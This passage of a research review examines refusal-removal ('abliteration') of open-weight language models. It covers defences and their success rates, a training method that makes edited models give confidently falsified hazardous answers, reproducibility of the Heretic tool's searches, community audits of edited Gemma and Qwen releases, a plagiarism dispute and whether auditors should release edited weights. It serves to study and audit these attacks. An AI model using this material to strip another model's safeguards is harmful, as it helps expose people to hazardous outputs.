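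The protection varied with the model and the test. Across the study's three sets of harmful prompts, abliteration and another simple attack succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time against defended models. Kuo and colleagues also trained models to resist a simulated abliteration. On Llama-3.1-8B, this training reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but did not protect against fine-tuning. The most balanced defence in the comparison combined the new training with TAR, and abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%.

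### Falsified answers and the limits of counting refusals

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts that people will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. The defended model refuses harmful requests as usual. Once someone removes its refusals, it tends to give fluent, confident answers that contain an essential error.

To produce this behaviour, Russinovich trains the model while simulating the removal of its refusals, and separately trains the unaltered model to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones normally. A test with a harmless marker phrase shows that a model can learn to behave differently before and after its refusals are removed. After training under simulated removal, Qwen3-14B produced the phrase in 0.55% of replies before real removal and 99.98% afterwards. A version that learned the phrase through ordinary training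 produced it in 78.31% of replies before removal and 0.14% afterwards.

Russinovich tested the full defence on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. A language-model judge checked the critical elements of each answer for fatal flaws, which are errors that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. In seven models, 51% to 90% of the answers had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in edited models without the defence. The defence failed the study's standard on the eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, where only 20% of the answers had a fatal flaw.

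A refusal count would miss this effect. The edited models do not decline, so a phrase list would find few refusals, and Heretic's search would treat the edit as a success. A better judge of refusal would not solve the problem, because the labelling rules in *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the judge used in Young's study, class "incorrect compliance" as compliance. Residual refusal would therefore be close to zero, and the defence would look ineffective even if nine in ten answers were wrong. According to Russinovich, a compliance classifier rates attacks on the defended models as about 100% successful.

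First-token KL divergence would probably not detect the effect either, because Heretic measures it on harmless prompts, and the defence is designed to leave answers to those prompts unchanged.

Even some scores for the quality of harmful answers don't reflect the errors. Russinovich used the automatic grader from StrongREJECT, a test of how useful a model's answers are to an attacker, to score edited models with and without the defence. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the average scores differed by at most 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet among answers that scored at least 0.5, fatal flaws were 15 to 87 percentage points more common with the defence. Another test gives credit when an answer contains the expected kinds of content, and when Russinovich falsified 24 high-scoring answers, none lost credit.

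Some wrong answers come from ordinary incompetence rather than deliberate falsification, so they can't all be counted as successes for the defence. In the edited gpt-oss-20b, 73% of answers had fatal flaws with the defence, compared with 45% without it. Separating the two causes requires a comparison with an undefended model that has also had its refusals removed.

Even when a model gives wrong answers at a high rate, users may still be able to obtain correct ones. By combining 64 answers to the same request, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The protection also depends on the developer never having released an undefended copy, because anyone with that copy could edit it instead.

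False answers can also be dangerous. In an audit of the outputs, Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have made the hazard worse, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. People who download an edited model for legitimate work could also receive confident falsehoods without knowing that the original developer trained the model to produce them.

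## Whether a released result can be reproduced

Most published results about an edited model come from one search on one computer. Someone who tries to repeat such a result may find that the downloaded file scores differently, that the recorded settings produce a different file, or that a second search ends with a much better or worse model. People use "reproducible" to mean that any one of these problems is absent, so a tool can truthfully offer reproducible runs even though its results vary widely between searches.

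### Four claims and the evidence for each

| What someone repeats | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring | The released file gets the same scores again | The file, the test prompts and the scoring software |
| The build | The published record produces the same file | The original model, the chosen trial's settings, the prompts used to compute the edit, and the software versions |
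| The search | A search with another seed finds a similar model | Several complete searches, with the same test after each |
| The test | The conclusion holds for other prompts and judges | Held-out prompts from several sources and labels from more than one judge |

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Someone might rebuild a file exactly even though the search that found it was unusually lucky. Two searches might produce quite different files with the same refusal rate.

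### The reproduction record in Heretic 1.3

The Heretic 1.3 release notes list reproducible runs as a new feature, which Vinay-Umrethe wrote and Weidmann revised. AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (5 May 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Weidmann promised an end to the complaint "I can't seem to get such low numbers on my own machine".

Young published such records in November 2026 and says they contain the configuration, a log of every trial, the required software, and checksums of the weights. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Heretic can read the record, repeat the search and export the model again. Comparing the checksums then shows whether the new file is identical to the original.

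The record is therefore mainly evidence that someone can rebuild the file. Repeating the search with the recorded seed also repeats its random choices, so it cannot show what another seed would have found. The repeated search also adds no new prompts or judges.

Young's records include a warning that reproducibility is not guaranteed, because Young had installed Heretic from a local copy. AutoKaam therefore overstates what the record guarantees when it calls it a "byte-for-byte recipe". Young's configurations also didn't fix the versions of the prompt datasets, so a later rebuild could compute the edit from different prompts if someone has changed them. Only 30 of the study's 46 main and control models have records, because the other 16 needed modified code. Nobody else can use a record to rebuild a model if the developer keeps the tool itself secret, as in the dispute covered by *reaper-abliteration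 analysis*.

Before version 1.3, Weidmann invited readers to score the edited Gemma 3 12B models themselves. He warned in the documentation that the exact values might depend on the platform and hardware, and named the software version and graphics processor used for the published table.

Hardware matters because different graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a small difference rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply may change too.

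### Scoring the released files again

During a search, Heretic leaves the original weights unchanged and applies each trial's edit alongside them. To release a model, it rebuilds the chosen edit, merges it into the weights and saves the result. It doesn't score the saved file that people download, so the only scores it produces are from the trial.

Young scored all 46 files on the original development prompts. For 37 of them, the refusal count was within two of the selected trial's count. The models ranked almost identically on the two sets of counts, with a correlation of 0.995. Individual replies could still have changed without altering the totals, but the search log contains only the counts, so it can't be used to check this.

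Young also re-scored the unedited models to check the scoring, and every count matched the one from the search. This is reassuring about the software, but the test is easy because unedited models refuse nearly every development prompt, leaving few borderline replies where a rounding difference could change the count.

Of the nine files whose refusal counts changed by more than two, four were ARA edits. The largest change among the other five was in a direction-based edit of Qwen3.5-4B, which rose from 30 refusals to 37. Young had searched, exported and re-scored that model on the same graphics processor, so a change of hardware cannot explain the rise. Merging the edit into the weights rounds them slightly, which may change some borderline replies.

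A file can also behave differently when its weights are identical. Gemma 2 limits the size of certain internal values. The software library that Heretic uses can run the model in two ways, and only one applies this limit. A setting in the original model selects the correct one, but the library dropped this setting when it saved Young's five edited versions of Gemma-2-27B. The table shows what happened to the version edited with MPOA.

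| Gemma-2-27B edited with MPOA | Refusals out of 100 | First-token KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Trial during the search | 74 | 0.099 |
| Released file, setting missing | 52 | 0.461 |
| Released file, setting restored | 74 | 0.104 |

Without the setting, the edit appeared to remove more refusals and do much more damage. A checksum of the weights would not have detected the error, because the weights had not changed. The error did not affect Young's held-out results, which came from different software that applies the limit anyway. Young corrected the settings on 6 November 2026 but withdrew all five files three days later, because Google's terms may forbid sharing them. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat these measurements on the original files.

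### Rebuilding a file from its settings

An edited model can be rebuilt exactly on the same machine. Young tested one copy of each of the ten edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B, later exported the same trials again for publication, and compared checksums. The two copies were identical in all ten cases, including the two ARA edits.

ARA results are harder to reproduce because the record stores the settings of ARA's inner optimisation, not the finished edit. Heretic has to run the optimisation again to rebuild the model, and a small rounding difference at one step can affect the next. Young ran all the searches for the larger models on one type of graphics processor but rebuilt half of the models on another.

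| Model edited with ARA | Processor used for rebuilding | Refusals, search → file | Divergence, search → file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Different | 10 → 16 | 0.062 → 0.098 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Different | 63 → 72 | 0.061 → 0.078 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Different | 16 → 21 | 0.099 → 0.100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Different | 28 → 21 | 0.085 → 0.107 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Same | 34 → 34 | 0.049 → 0.049 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Same | 48 → 49 | 0.053 → 0.055 |
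| Mistral-Small-2409 | Same | 4 → 6 | 0.066 → 0.067 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Same | 6 → 6 | 0.083 → 0.083 |

Refusal counts drifted by 5 to 9 for the four models rebuilt on different hardware and by at most 2 for the other four. If hardware made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that those four models had the four largest drifts. Young scored all eight files on the same type of processor, so scoring is unlikely to have caused the difference.

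However, the four models that drifted were all Qwen or Gemma, and the four that did not drift were all OLMo or Mistral, so some property of the Qwen and Gemma models could be responsible. Rebuilding those models on the processor used for the search would distinguish between the two explanations, and Young lists this as future work.

In an unreviewed report, a Heretic user described a much larger discrepancy, in which the same ARA trial gave 52 refusals on one machine and 11 on another.

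Drift doesn't invalidate Young's held-out results, because those describe the released files, but it weakens the link between a file and the search that chose it. For example, the Gemma-4-31B file exceeded the divergence cap after rebuilding. With the re-scored divergence, the selection rule would have rejected its trial and chosen another that also had 28 refusals. If every trial in that search had drifted by the same amount, the best eligible one would have had 45 refusals.

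### Searching again with a different seed

A new search usually changes the result more than a rebuild does. Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a second seed, then tested each newly selected model on the same 972 held-out prompts. The residual refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2.

The average across the ten models was 29.1% with one seed and 29.2% with the other, so neither seed was better overall. The figure rose for some models and fell for others, and two versions made with the same method often refused different prompts. Agreement between the two versions, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.08, which is close to chance, to 0.79.

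These changes had a large effect on the comparison between the older and newer model. The table shows how many percentage points more often the newer model refused than the older one.

| Method | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal of one direction | +34.1 | +44.3 |
| MPOA | +4.2 | +30.1 |
| SOM | +9.7 | +29.6 |
| J-space | +21.2 | +10.6 |
| Average of the four direction-based methods | +17.3 | +28.7 |
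| ARA | +14.2 | 0.0 |

With the first seed, ARA lost nearly as much effectiveness on the newer model as the direction-based methods did. With the second, it lost none, while the direction-based methods lost more than with the first. A researcher who had run only the second set of searches could have presented the results as strong support for Weidmann's claim about ARA, although the first set gives it almost no support.

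Three of the second searches differed from the first in more than the seed, because they ran out of memory and had to process fewer prompts at a time. Without those three, the estimated standard deviation between runs falls from 9.2 points to 7.2, which is still large.

The choice of method was more reproducible than the exact refusal rate. Method accounted for 94% of the variance among the ten edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B and 88% among those of Qwen3.5-4B. With five methods and two runs of each, chance alone would produce about 44% on average, but the results still suggest that a second search would often find that the same methods work well on a given model.

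The standard deviation also gives a rough idea of how many searches a comparison needs. If a researcher averages n searches for each of two models, the 95% interval for the difference extends either way by about

1.96 × 9.2 × √(2/n)

That is 25 points with one search per model, 18 with two and just under 10 with seven. Seven searches per model would take about two hours with a direction-based method and nine and a half with ARA, at Young's median times for the larger models. Two seeds, the minimum Young recommends, would therefore reveal large instability but would not give a precise comparison.

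### Changing the prompts and the judge

Even a result that holds across many searches may depend on the test. For all five methods, Young's development counts and held-out results rank the two small Qwen models in opposite order. After plain removal of one direction, the older model had 55 refusals on the 100 development prompts and the newer one had 30. On the held-out prompts, as scored by WildGuard, the older model refused 20.6% and the newer one 54.6%. Someone who rebuilt both model files exactly but scored them only on the development prompts would conclude that refusals were easier to remove from the newer model.

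Other changes to the test mattered less. The held-out set contains 44 prompts that closely match prompts in the dataset used for the searches. Leaving them out changed each difference between an older and a newer model by at most 1.9 points. When Young counted harmful answers instead of refusals, the overall conclusions stayed the same, but conclusions about particular models and methods were less stable. Of the 21 comparisons between an older and a newer model, 5 changed direction or statistical significance with the HarmBench classifier, and 6 did with WildGuard's harm labels.

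### The Qwen3.8-27B discrepancy

The model card for heretic-org's ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B reports 0 refusals out of 100. Young ran ARA on the same model with the same default settings and got 59. Memory problems had interrupted that run, so Young repeated it from the beginning and got 63.

Other people's results for the same model vary just as much. OS-Software's *Qwen3.8-27B-MTP-heretic-ja* also reports 0 refusals with ARA. amarck's *Qwen3.8-27B-Heretic* reports 66 with Heretic's standard methods, and Featherless' *Qwen3.8-27B-Heretic* reports 53 with another direction-based edit.

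| Edited version of Qwen3.8-27B | Method | Trials completed | Refusals out of 100 | Reported divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heretic-org | ARA | 60 | 0 | 0.054 |
| OS-Software | ARA | Not given | 0 | 0.053 |
| Young, interrupted search | ARA | 99 | 59 | At most 0.1 |
| Young, repeated search | ARA | 100 | 63 | 0.061 |
| amarck | Standard methods | 138 | 66 | 0.009 |
| Featherless | Direction-based | 80 | 53 | 0.008 |

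The last two edits changed the model far less than the others, so their higher refusal counts are not surprising. The ARA results do conflict, because their reported divergences are similar but their refusal counts are very different.

Luck in the search is one possible explanation. Young's two counts are close, but both searches used the same seed and began with the same 30 random trials, so they are little evidence of what other seeds would find. However, the gap of about 60 refusals is much larger than 35, the biggest difference between seeds in the small pair. The second report of 0 refusals also makes a single lucky search a less likely explanation. Selection bias makes any zero chosen from many trials look slightly too good, but it could hardly explain a gap this large.

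The software may also have differed. OS-Software used a modified version of Heretic 1.4, while Young used Heretic 2.0. If heretic-org also used another version, the same default settings could have produced a different edit.

The scores may not measure the same thing. The unedited Qwen3.8-27B had 98 refusals in Young's test, 100 in OS-Software's and 87 in the test Featherless describes. The reported divergences could also be of different kinds. If the 0.054 on heretic-org's card is not a first-token KL divergence, the edit might exceed Young's cap. All eight of Young's ARA searches on the larger models found a trial that exceeded the cap and had no refusals.

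The refusal count on the model card may come from a search trial that doesn't quite match the released file. Young's own ARA edit of this model had 63 refusals during the search and 72 in the released file.

Young also tested heretic-org's file, which the study's appendices confirm is the public ARA model, on the held-out prompts. It refused 26.4% of them, compared with 40.4% for Young's own ARA edit. The card's count of 0 refusals in 100 puts the upper limit for the true rate at about 3.7%, so the two results would be incompatible if the tests were equivalent. But the tests used different prompts and different ways of identifying refusals, so the held-out result does not prove that the card is wrong.

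The two files differ by 14.0 points on the held-out prompts, well within the variation Young estimates between two searches. So they may be much more alike than the counts of 0 and 63 suggest.

The discrepancy matters for the comparison between model generations because the larger Qwen pair is the main evidence against Weidmann's claim about ARA. If heretic-org's edit replaced Young's, the increase in refusal after ARA would be 20.3 points instead of 34.4. That still exceeds the 10.7-point increase under direction-based methods, but the gap between the two kinds of edit would shrink from about 24 points to about 10.

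Young proposes to run heretic-org's reported trial through the study's own software and tests. A score near zero would mean that Young's searches had probably missed a much better edit. A score near 60 would point to differences in software, hardware or scoring. A simpler check would be to score heretic-org's released file on the 100 development prompts, as Young did for the study's own files. That would show whether the zero on the card describes the released model, without rebuilding it.

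## Who audits the released models and what makes an audit independent

The disputed count of zero refusals for Qwen3.8-27B comes from heretic-org, the Heretic project's official organisation. The project built the tool, edited the model and published the score. The count may still be correct, but confirming it requires someone outside the project to test the model in a different way.

An audit can be independent in four respects, each of which guards against a different error.

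| The audit is independent of | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| The developer | Someone with a stake in the result picks favourable models, tests or runs |
| The optimised measures | The search has already driven these scores down, so they look good even if refusals or damage remain |
| The search prompts | An edit that happens to suit certain prompts looks better than it would on new ones |
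| The judge's training data | A judge that learned from the same material as a model labels that model's replies differently from others |

An audit can be independent in some of these ways but not others. If a university team reran Heretic's refusal count on the development prompts, the team would be independent of the developer, but it would still be using the same measure and prompts that were used to select the model.

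### How independent Young's study is

Young calls the 2026 evaluation independent in the sense that its final results do not come from either of the two optimised measures. Young also fixed the set of 1,322 held-out prompts before generating any replies, so could not drop prompts that gave inconvenient results.

The audit prompts are almost independent of the prompts used in the search. Of the 44 harmful prompts that match the search data, 26 come from StrongREJECT and 17 from JailbreakBench, both public test sets. Young identified matches by looking for similar wording, so the check could have missed paraphrases.

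All four public test sets appeared before the oldest model in the study, so developers may also have trained their models on the test prompts, which could explain some refusals. Young's set of 200 malicious-code requests appeared in May 2026, after nine of the ten original models, but Young drew it from existing public collections. The set is also not independent of the auditor, because Young compiled it. These requests make up about a fifth of the harmful prompts but account for 52% of the average difference in refusal between the older and newer unedited models in the four larger pairs.

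The judges are not fully independent of the models either. WildGuard shares a developer and some training data with the OLMo models, so it might classify their refusals more accurately than those of other models. Young's second judge, Qwen3Guard, provides a useful check. ARA held up better than direction-based edits on the newer OLMo model, by 39.3 percentage points with WildGuard's labels and 35.0 with Qwen3Guard's. But Qwen3Guard shares a developer with the study's four Qwen models, so it is a less independent check on those. Young collected no human labels, which would help with both problems.

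Young also has a small connection to the tool. The change log for Heretic 1.1, by p-e-w, credits a contributor named ricyoung with fixing an error that occurred when a Hugging Face user's profile lacked certain fields. The code for Young's study is in a GitHub account with the same name, so the contributor is almost certainly Young. The fix had nothing to do with the search or the scoring, and ricyoung is not among the contributors that Heretic lists for version 1.3. Readers of an audit should know that Young has helped to improve the tool, though one bug fix does not make Young a member of the project or give the project any control over Young's research. The results show little sign of favouritism. Young's 2025 comparison recorded a larger average loss of mathematical ability for Heretic than for two other tools, and the 2026 study gave only limited support to Weidmann's claim about ARA.

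A more important limit is that Young made 56 of the 64 edited models in the study, so the same person usually edited the model and scored it. The fixed selection rule and the published records reduce this concern. Young released the configuration and trial log of every search and the judges' labels for every reply, so an outsider can apply a different selection rule, or leave out a group of prompts, and recalculate the results without running a model. However, Young did not preregister the study and added several analyses, labelled as exploratory, after seeing the results.

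### A community audit of Gemma 4 12B

Hobbyists also audit one another's models. For Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, the pseudonymous developer DreamFast compared Google's original model with twelve edited versions in August 2026. Ten had permanently edited weights, and two were adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the original. DreamFast chose the twelve for popularity and recency, so they are not a random sample of what people publish.

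DreamFast gave each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and used a general-purpose language model, GLM-5.2, to judge whether the replies contained what the user had asked for. It also ran 13 ability tests, measured first-token KL divergence and compared each model's weight files with those of the original model. The next table gives some of the results. Its last column shows how often a model ran out of tokens before answering a school mathematics problem.

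| Version | Harmful requests fulfilled | First-token KL divergence | Change on MMLU-Pro (points) | Mathematics problems left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 0 | 0 | 7.6% |
| huihui-ai | 89.8% | 0.843 | −5.6 | 24.0% |
| TrevorJS | 85.8% | 0.087 | −2.0 | 8.6% |
| llmfan46 (ARA) | 76.3% | 0.181 | −6.2 | 8.3% |
| prithivMLmods | 72.5% | 0.064 | −0.2 | 8.0% |
| OpenYourMind | 67.0% | 2.279 | −22.4 | 38.2% |
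| heterodoxin | 45.8% | 0.193 | −0.2 | 8.3% |

The twelve versions share one original and cover a much wider range of divergence than Young's cap allowed, so they are a better test of whether large divergences indicate damage. Their rankings by first-token KL divergence and by drop in MMLU-Pro score have a correlation of about 0.7. Divergence therefore seems to help identify badly damaged models, although twelve versions give only a rough estimate. It is much less useful for separating models in the middle of the range. The versions by llmfan46 and heterodoxin have almost the same divergence, but one lost 6.2 points and the other 0.2.

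The compliance ranking depends heavily on what HarmBench contains. A quarter of its requests are for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and these account for 56 of the 84 requests that the original model fulfilled. The judge gave credit only for real text, so a model that complied but could not reproduce the lyrics counted as refusing. Without the copyright requests, one version moves from fifth to second and another falls from third to sixth.

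DreamFast also ran a phrase-based classifier, which scored the compliance of huihui-ai's version 13.3 points lower than the judge, GLM-5.2, and that of another version 8.0 points higher. DreamFast concludes that the classifier, not the judge, miscounts. The disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong, and DreamFast reports no comparison of the judge with human labels.

Excluding unfinished mathematics answers from the score is also questionable. OpenYourMind's version solved 53.1% of the problems, compared with 82.0% for the original. Counting only the problems each model finished, the scores are 86.0% and 88.7%, which DreamFast calls the true measure of capability. This helps separate wrong answers from missing ones, but a model probably runs out of tokens more often on hard problems, so leaving those out makes the test easier, especially for the models that run out most often. In another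 DreamFast benchmark, which FriendliAI reproduces, an edited model seemed to have lost 41% on mathematics. Excluding unfinished answers brought it within 0.2 points of the original, but someone who needed those answers would not consider the two models equally capable.

In some cases, DreamFast did not audit exactly the model that people download. Six versions had incomplete configuration files, which DreamFast repaired without changing the weights. The makers of the two adapters had also published copies with the adapter merged into the model, but rounding had erased most of the edit in those copies. DreamFast tested the separate adapters, so the adapters' scores do not describe the merged files.

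The audit is independent of the phrase count and probably of most of the harmful search prompts, since Young found only one match between the search data and 159 HarmBench requests. Its divergence figures are less independent because they use the same measure as Heretic's search and a set of harmless prompts with the same name. DreamFast made none of the twelve versions but has published a model of the same kind, *qwen3-8b-heretic*, which was edited with Heretic. DreamFast invited the adapters' author to comment and published the full response. The author attributed the remaining refusals to subjects left out of the training prompts, and agreed that most of the drop in the mathematics score came from unfinished answers.

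Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* extends the comparison to 23 edited versions of a smaller model, but it comes from the same auditor, so it does not independently check the method. These audits and Young's tests of eight public releases cover 43 edited models in total, some of them made with tools other than Heretic. That is a small fraction of the models published with Heretic alone, so most released models have probably never had an outside audit.

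### The dispute over Reaper

A dispute over another tool shows why a model's origin and its performance need separate evidence. The pseudonymous publisher HauhauCS offers models with their refusals removed. According to *reaper-abliteration analysis*, which DreamFast published, 22 of these models together had more than five million monthly downloads in April 2026. HauhauCS described the methods as private and claimed on the model cards that the models refused none of 465 prompts and had lost no capability.

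DreamFast recovered deleted copies of a program called reaper-abliteration, whose metadata contained HauhauCS's name. Six of its eight known versions were still on the file servers of PyPI, the main public index of Python software, and DreamFast reconstructed a seventh from another service. The recovered code contains all seven of Heretic 1.2's file names, 31 of its function names and 30 of its 32 refusal phrases, including the fragment "violat". According to a comment beside the phrase list, the list's format ensures that it "does not duplicate line-for-line with any fork". Reaper is about three times as long as Heretic and adds features such as a refusal detector that does not rely on phrases.

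Weidmann examined the code and alleged that its developer had plagiarised Heretic and probably used a language model to disguise the copying. He also alleged a breach of Heretic's licence, which requires modified versions to keep its copyright notices and remain under the same terms. The recovered packages carry a different licence and do not credit Heretic. Weidmann knows Heretic's code better than anyone, but he is the alleged victim, so his statement is not the independent verification that DreamFast calls it. HauhauCS does not appear to have replied publicly to the allegations. The remarks about private methods were made before DreamFast published the analysis.

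The shared names and phrases are strong evidence that Reaper's code derives from Heretic's, but they do not show that HauhauCS used Reaper to make the published models. DreamFast acknowledges assuming this link based on the names, the metadata and the timing of releases.

The model files provide some further evidence. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones isolates the edit, which we can compare with other edits using cosine similarity. For Qwen3-4B, HauhauCS's edit had a median similarity of 0.966 to a published Heretic edit, while new runs of Heretic reached at most 0.862. DreamFast infers that HauhauCS kept most of the published edit and changed or skipped the rest.

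That explanation is plausible, but the comparison needs a good baseline. Edits that target the same refusal direction should resemble one another even without copying, as the figure of 0.862 suggests, and more runs might have produced a closer match. Low similarity does not prove separate origins either. In the Gemma 4 12B audit, the ten permanently edited versions had similarities near zero, although the makers of several had used Heretic.

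File forensics also reveals little about how well a model works. huihui-ai's version of Gemma changed 12 of the model's 666 weight tensors (blocks of weights) and fulfilled the largest number of harmful requests, while OpenYourMind's changed 620 and fulfilled fewer. Whether a tool is original or copied doesn't determine the quality of the models it makes.

DreamFast therefore tested HauhauCS's performance claims separately, on five models. The claim about refusals held up fairly well. Three models refused nothing on HarmBench, and the other two gave only a few refusals or unfinished replies. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell by 2.2 to 8.2 points, contradicting the claim of no lost capability. HauhauCS had also said that divergence was usually about a tenth of what a Heretic edit would produce, while DreamFast measured between about half and four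 times the Heretic level. An independent researcher, shinao39, also found clear losses on TruthfulQA and MMLU in one of the models. These results do not depend on whether the allegation of copying is true.

### A minimal audit protocol

Young proposes a minimal protocol for testing how well a model's safeguards resist removal. Each part guards against an error that could change the conclusion.

| Requirement | Error it guards against |
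|---|---|
| At least one direction-based and one optimisation-based method | Mistaking the failure of one method for a strong safeguard |
| At least two seeds for each model and method | Mistaking a lucky or unlucky search for a property of the model |
| Held-out prompts from more than one source | Generalising from one kind of request, such as malicious code |
| At least two automatic judges | Depending on the quirks of one judge |
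| Results at more than one divergence cap | Reporting a ranking that holds only at one cap |
| Full-sequence divergence and ability tests | Missing damage that does not affect the first token |
| Human labels for a sample of replies | Trusting labels that are wrong, including those on which the judges agree |

Young's suggested samples for human labelling, 100 disputed replies and 50 agreed ones, are a reasonable start but leave considerable uncertainty. When two judges disagree about whether a reply is a refusal, one of them must be wrong. Young's margin of about 6 points therefore assumes that one judge is wrong in 10% of these cases and the other in 90%. If both judges are wrong equally often, the margin is

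1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.098

or about 10 points. And if the human labellers find no errors among the 50 agreed replies, the Wilson formula still allows a shared error rate of up to 7.1%. That is higher than the entire measured refusal rate of several edited models.

Young's own study does not fully meet the protocol. It used only one seed for the larger models, reports held-out results for only one cap, and has no human labels. Computing time is not a major obstacle to more searches, since all the recorded work took 69.3 hours on single graphics processors. About half of that was evaluation, so each extra search also requires time to test another model. Human labelling would be harder because people would have to read a large amount of harmful text.

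Someone auditing a single released file can skip the repeated searches and the comparison of methods, because the edit already exists. They still need new prompts, more than one judge, ability tests and some human labels. They should also disclose any connection with the file's maker and publish the file's checksum so that readers can identify the tested version.

### Whether auditors should release edited weights

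Releasing edited weights lets others check audit scores against the exact files they describe. Published settings are not always a substitute, since an ARA edit rebuilt on different hardware may behave differently. Other researchers can also use the released models to test defences. However, each file is a working model with its refusals removed, and a licence that prohibits misuse cannot prevent it.

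Auditors face this dilemma only when they make their own edits. DreamFast could audit files that were already public, as Young did with eight of the models. For the 46 main and control models that Young created, the decision depended on the original model.

| Young's edited models | Number | Access |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 5 | Anyone with a Hugging Face account, after automatic approval |
| Gemma-2-27B | 5 | Withheld |
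| All others | 36 | Public |

Young's main defence is that releasing more versions adds little danger, because other people had already published versions with refusals removed for nine of the ten original models. This is reasonable, but a new version could still refuse less than the existing ones. Young acknowledges that the existing versions may not be equally effective, and did not test any of them for four of the nine models.

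The exception is OLMo-2-32B, for which Young found no earlier public edit. The most effective of the five edits refused only about 0.5% of the held-out harmful prompts, so Young may have been the first to make such a model easy to download. Young responded by requiring approval for access to the files, but approval is automatic, so Young has a record of who asked for them without restricting who can have them.

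Young withheld the Gemma-2-27B models for a legal reason. Google's policy forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", and Young could not establish whether that covers sharing a model without its trained refusals. Other people had already published edits of this model, so withholding five more probably prevents little misuse. If the decision had been based on the risk of misuse, there would have been a stronger case for withholding the OLMo-2-32B edits.

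Public files can also be taken down, so an auditor who relies on someone else's files may be unable to show them to a later reviewer. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the Heretic project removed all its edited Llama models after a notice sent on Meta's behalf. The full legal claims are not public, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*.

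A safer option is to publish labels without the harmful replies. Young's release gives the labels that the judges and the phrase list assigned to each model's reply to each prompt, but omits the text. Readers can use the labels to recalculate refusal rates, compare judges and look for differences between types of prompt. Without the text, they cannot check whether a label is correct or test a new judge. For a public model, they could generate the replies again and apply the same version of the judge. For the Gemma-2-27B edits, they would first have to rebuild the models.

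Auditors could close much of this gap without releasing more weights. They could publish the replies to the 350 harmless prompts in full, since those carry little risk. A small group of outside reviewers could label a sample of the harmful replies under an agreement not to share them. This would provide the missing human check, and the sample would be far less dangerous to hand over than a complete edited model.
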